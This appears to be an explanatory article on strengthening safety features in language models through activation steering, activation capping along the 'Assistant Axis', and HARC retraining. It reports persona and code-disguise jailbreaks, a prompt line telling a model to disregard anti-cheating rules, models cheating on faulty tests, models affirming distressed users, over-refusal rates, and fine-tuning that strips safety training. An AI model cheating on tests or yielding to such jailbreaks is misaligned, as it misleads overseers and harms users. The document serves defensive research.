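If a protective feature is too weak, a developer can strengthen it in three ways. The first is to add a fixed amount of the feature direction to every hidden state. The second is to set a minimum strength and change only the hidden states where the feature falls below it. The third is to retrain the model to produce a stronger feature by itself.

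### Which failures each repair can fix

The earlier toy model refuses when 0.5a − q > 1, where a is the strength of the harm feature and q is the push toward answering. The table shows what happens under two repairs, one that adds 3 to a and one that raises a to 5 whenever it is lower.

| Request | a | q | Unaltered | Add 3 | Minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, feature too weak | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75, answers | 2.25, refuses | 2.5, refuses |
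| Harmful, feature opposed | 4 | 2 | 0, answers | 1.5, refuses | 0.5, answers |
| Harmful, feature absent at the decision token | 0 | 0 | 0, answers | 1.5, refuses | 2.5, refuses |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25, answers | 1.75, refuses | 2.5, refuses |

A minimum does little for an opposed feature, because the feature already has almost normal strength. If the model's output doesn't depend on the feature at all, the factor of 0.5 becomes 0 and neither repair has any effect. Only retraining can change that factor.

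The harmless request is a bigger problem because both repairs make the model refuse it. A minimum therefore suits a feature that should be strong nearly all the time. A minimum for refusal would need to apply only under a condition such as a high harm reading, as the alarm for weak refusal did. The best-known use of a minimum avoids this problem because its feature, how closely the model's behavior matches its usual assistant persona, is normally strong.

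### How to find the Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can also play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the two in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure is a difference of means:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five prompts for each role, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
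2. The model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character.
3. For each role with at least ten fully in-character answers, they averaged the hidden states over the answer tokens to get a role vector.
4. They averaged the hidden states in the same way for the model's ordinary answers to these questions.
5. They subtracted the average role vector from the ordinary average.

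The result is the Assistant Axis. Consultants and analysts lie toward its Assistant end, while ghosts and hermits lie toward the other end. Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the role vectors vary most, without using any information about which state was the Assistant's. The cosine between this direction and the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so closeness to the Assistant seems to be a major difference between characters and not just a product of the subtraction.

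Steering along the axis changed the models' behavior. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign the model a character likely to help with harmful requests. The steered models usually redirected the request instead of refusing it. For example, Llama playing an eco-extremist suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but suggested boycotts when steered toward the Assistant.

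### Drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations

Lu and colleagues measured how models move along the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, using other language models to play the user and running 100 conversations for each topic. The models mostly stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted much further from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. The pattern held in all three models and with three different models playing the user, although Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks.

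The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift. The text of a user's message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Readings tended to be high after requests for checklists and technical explanations, and low after demands that the model describe its inner experience. Successive messages tend to share a topic, so part of the 53 to 77% may reflect the whole conversation rather than the latest message alone.

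Ordinary questions could also strengthen the feature. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and Qwen answered a series of unethical questions. After several requests for explanations, its reading on the feature returned to the normal range, and it refused about half the time when asked to help with a fake passport.

Fifteen turns may be too few to establish that models don't drift while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found that some changed substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves.

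### How well the axis predicts harmful answers

Lu and colleagues then tested whether a low reading predicts harm. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful questions, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

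Much of the remaining variation depends on the character. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end, so a high reading is fairly good evidence that the model will behave well. A low reading is much weaker evidence that it will behave badly.

Lu and colleagues interpret their results to mean that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not certain. If so, a minimum on this axis protects against the model playing a demon by making it harder to play any character, even an angel. That restriction may be acceptable for a medical helpline but not for an app that writes fiction. A second direction that separates kind characters from cruel ones could make the intervention more selective. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the axis captures only one notion of the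 Assistant and that a single linear direction is probably too simple.

### Activation capping

Activation capping replaces each hidden state h at a chosen layer by

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the minimum strength. Suppose τ = 5. For a state with strength 2, the formula gives min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so it adds 3v and the strength becomes 5. For a state with strength 7, it gives min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. Despite its name, this version of capping sets a lower limit. Replacing min with max would set an upper one.

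The formula uses raw strength, so a state's length affects the result. The earlier example state, with strength 4, gets a small increase, but the same state at twice the length is unchanged. This probably matters little in Llama and Qwen, the two models that Lu and colleagues capped, because state lengths vary little in those families. In a Gemma model where lengths vary widely, a minimum on relative strength might be more consistent.

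To choose τ, the researchers compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of readings from 912,000 answers, some ordinary and some in character. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the research gives roughly 50%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The jailbreaks originally succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26 to 35% of them working. The researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report these results, so performance on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

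Capping also changed the models' behavior in longer conversations. Without it, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality," and Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen responded with appropriate caution, and Llama recognized signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. Reusing the messages makes the comparison fair, but real users might have responded differently to the calmer replies.

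### When a low reading is normal

Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behavior alone. Lu and colleagues note that the threshold, the 25th percentile, is close to the average reading of ordinary Assistant answers. If those readings are spread evenly around their average, nearly half of ordinary answers fall below the threshold and are changed. Most of these changes are probably small, which fits the stable benchmark scores, but capping may also affect conversations that have not gone wrong.

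Language is a clearer case. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure for finding the axis on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They then measured the model's default state in each language against the English axis and threshold. Only the English default was above the threshold, so capping would raise the default state in the other 30 languages. The increase would tend to be largest for languages with little text on the web.

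These lower readings may indicate some safety risk. Models are easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default state in those languages is already closer to role-playing. But the readings could also differ for reasons unrelated to safety. Comparing capped and uncapped answers to ordinary questions in each language would show whether the extra push helps or hurts.

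The axis also varies with language. Its cosine with the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. Adding 3 along the English axis would therefore raise the strength along the Swahili axis by only about 1.1. Even so, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own in jailbreak tests across nine languages, where strong steering toward the Assistant cut the rate of clear, useful help with harmful requests from 51% to 23%. Setting a separate threshold for each language may therefore matter more than using a separate direction.

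### Why capping takes several layers

Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect, eight in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. One possible reason is that later layers undo the change, as Hahami and colleagues saw when they injected concept vectors into a Llama model. Suppose capping one layer raises a feature's strength from 2 to 5, and each later layer lowers it by 1. After three more layers, the strength is back to 2. Capping every layer would restore it to 5 each time.

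Strengthening a feature at several layers is less risky with a minimum strength than with a fixed addition. Adding 3 at each of eight layers adds 24 in total if nothing cancels it. With a constant minimum of 5 and a starting strength of 2, the first layer adds 3 and the others add nothing unless the strength falls again. In practice each layer has its own minimum, so later layers may still add something.

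### Testing a fixed amount against a minimum

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. To find a direction associated with following rules against cheating, they put such rules in the prompt and compared the model's reasoning when it cited them with the rest of its reasoning. They then removed the rules and, at a single layer, either added the direction to every reasoning token or enforced a minimum along it.

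They also computed a cheating direction and weakened it by subtracting a fixed amount or setting a maximum. The last column of the table gives results on the original tasks, whose tests were correct.

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honest work | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Rule direction, minimum of 5 | 22% | 50% | 82% |
| Rule direction, minimum of 10 | 20% | 62% | 78% |
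| Rule direction, minimum of 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Rule direction, add 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Rule direction, add 16 | 3% | 83% | 68% |
| Cheating direction, maximum of −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cheating direction, subtract 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Rules in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Adding the rule direction clearly worked better than the lower minimums. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so 22% against 3% is 13 cases against 2. The highest minimum had 6 cases and addition had 2, a difference that could be due to chance, as could the differences in solved tasks.

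The minimum may have done worse because it changed the states less. Adding 8 moves every token by 8, while a minimum of 10 moves a token with strength 7 by only 3. In a second test, on written tasks unrelated to coding, the model cheated on 42% of prompts without steering. A minimum of 40 reduced this to 30%, while adding 24 reduced it to 27% and adding 32 to 29%, so the two methods can perform about equally well. Using a single layer may also have made the minimum less effective, given what Lu and colleagues found.

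Meek and colleagues argue that limits are safer in principle because they change fewer states, by smaller amounts, and with more predictable results. The number of altered tokens matters most in long runs. Suppose each altered token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious mistake. Over 80,000 tokens, roughly the length of their agents' runs, altering every token gives a 55% chance of at least one serious mistake. Altering 5% of tokens gives a 4% chance, but altering half gives 33%. The advantage therefore depends on the feature usually being above the minimum.

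It is also hard to predict which other behaviors will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread, and the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of them. Strengthening one behavior could increase a second even though strengthening the second reduced the first. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that the balance between the intended change and lost capability depends on the combination of layer and steering coefficient.

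Prompting worked about as well as the best steering in Meek and colleagues' coding test, and it is much simpler. ContextEcho likewise found that a single reminder largely restored a model's usual assistant manner. But a user can counteract a prompt more easily. When Meek and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, the prompt lost most of its benefit. They didn't test the steered models with this sentence, so we don't know how much better steering would hold up.

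### Training a model to connect harmfulness with refusal

Retraining can make a feature strong on some requests and weak on others. HARC, a training method from Chua and colleagues, does this with the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They first measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from successful jailbreaks. DAN, which assigns a persona, left the harmfulness reading high but lowered the refusal reading. PAIR, which rewrites the request, did the opposite. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, lowered both. With DAN and PAIR, both readings became high as the model wrote its harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it.

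The PAIR result is awkward for any repair that only strengthens refusal, because those prompts already activated the refusal direction and the model answered anyway. HARC therefore trains both directions, before and during the answer. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the training loss is

loss = max(0, 0.5 − c(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − c(refusal))

Here c(harm) is the cosine between the hidden state and the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. The second term, c(refusal), is the same quantity for the refusal direction, measured in the formatting after the instruction. If the cosines are 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and it reaches zero once both cosines are at least 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the loss is

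loss = max(0, c(harm)) + max(0, c(refusal))

which is zero only if neither cosine is positive. Training therefore encourages a minimum relative strength on harmful prompts and a maximum on harmless ones, which is the condition that a plain minimum on refusal lacks. It also asks for a large change. To reach a cosine of 0.5, the strength of the example state would have to rise from 4 to about 11.3.

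Chua and colleagues apply the same kind of loss to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. Training changes only added weights, which equal about 1% of the model's size.

The next table gives each model's average harm score over four jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of harmless requests it refused in two tests.

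| Model | Training | Harm score | Refused, XSTest | Refused, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.43 | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal examples only | 0.16 | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 0.09 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 0.63 | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal examples only | 0.26 | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 0.13 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 0.62 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
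| Llama-3.1-70B | HARC | 0.06 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | None | 0.52 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HARC | 0.15 | 3.5% | 14.8% |

In the small models, HARC greatly reduced harm with little or no increase in unnecessary refusals. Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. Training on refusal examples alone also reduced harm but made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Removing only the direction terms from HARC roughly doubled the harm score on three of the attacks, from 0.12 to 0.23 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen. The direction terms therefore add to the gains from refusal examples and from keeping the model close to the original.

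Over-refusal increases more in the large models. Qwen-2.5-72B refused more than five times as many harmless CoCoNot requests after training as before, although Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal in the large models as close to the original level. A developer would have to decide whether the reduction in harm justifies this increase.

Chua and colleagues also tested CAST, which adds a refusal vector while the model runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the harm score only from 0.43 to 0.36 and raised refusals on XSTest from 10.9% to 28.3%. They used the settings from CAST's published demonstration, so a tuned version might have done better.

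### What the model does not recognize

HARC had the least effect on CodeAttack, where the harm score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say gives almost no training signal when a hidden state is nearly at right angles to both directions. The formula doesn't support that, because the gradient of the cosine c with respect to a hidden state of norm r has length √(1 − c²)/r, which is largest at right angles, where c = 0. A more likely explanation is that the training data contained no prompts from this attack, and nothing in the model's internal states led it to treat disguised requests like the plainly harmful ones it had seen.

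They propose computing the directions from data that includes such attacks, which could help if the model represents the harm somewhere else. Adding the attacks to the training data would address the gap more directly. If the model doesn't detect that the code hides a harmful request, there is no weak harm signal to strengthen, and training must first teach it to do so.

A safety feature can be weakly active even when the model recognizes harm, because other features may be suppressing it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for such suppression with a measure called counterfactual activation potential. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe using this measure on 50 features distinguished harmful prompts that the model refused from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.657 for the same features' ordinary activations. A similar test on harmful prompts that the model answered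 could help developers decide whether to strengthen a safety feature or remove whatever suppresses it.

Retraining can also build a missing connection between harmfulness and refusal, and HARC seems to do something like this. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much closer in the trained layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and they stayed closer in later layers. The refusal-cliff repair may also have changed such connections, but it didn't target a particular direction.

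### Whether a repair lasts

Adding a feature or enforcing a minimum strength works only while the operator keeps the intervention on. Retraining stores the repair in the model's weights, but someone with access to those weights can remove it with further training. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC-trained Llama-3.1-8B to roughly its original behavior. Circuit Breakers, a method that changes hidden states more broadly, remained partly effective until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC's narrow change preserves the model's general abilities but also makes the repair easier to undo.

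Ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally weaken a repair. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning models on harmless tasks and found that two of them left the model's persona virtually unchanged, even after extensive training. One of these, KL regularization, penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, much as HARC does on harmless prompts. However, a model could keep its persona and still lose the link between harmfulness and refusal.
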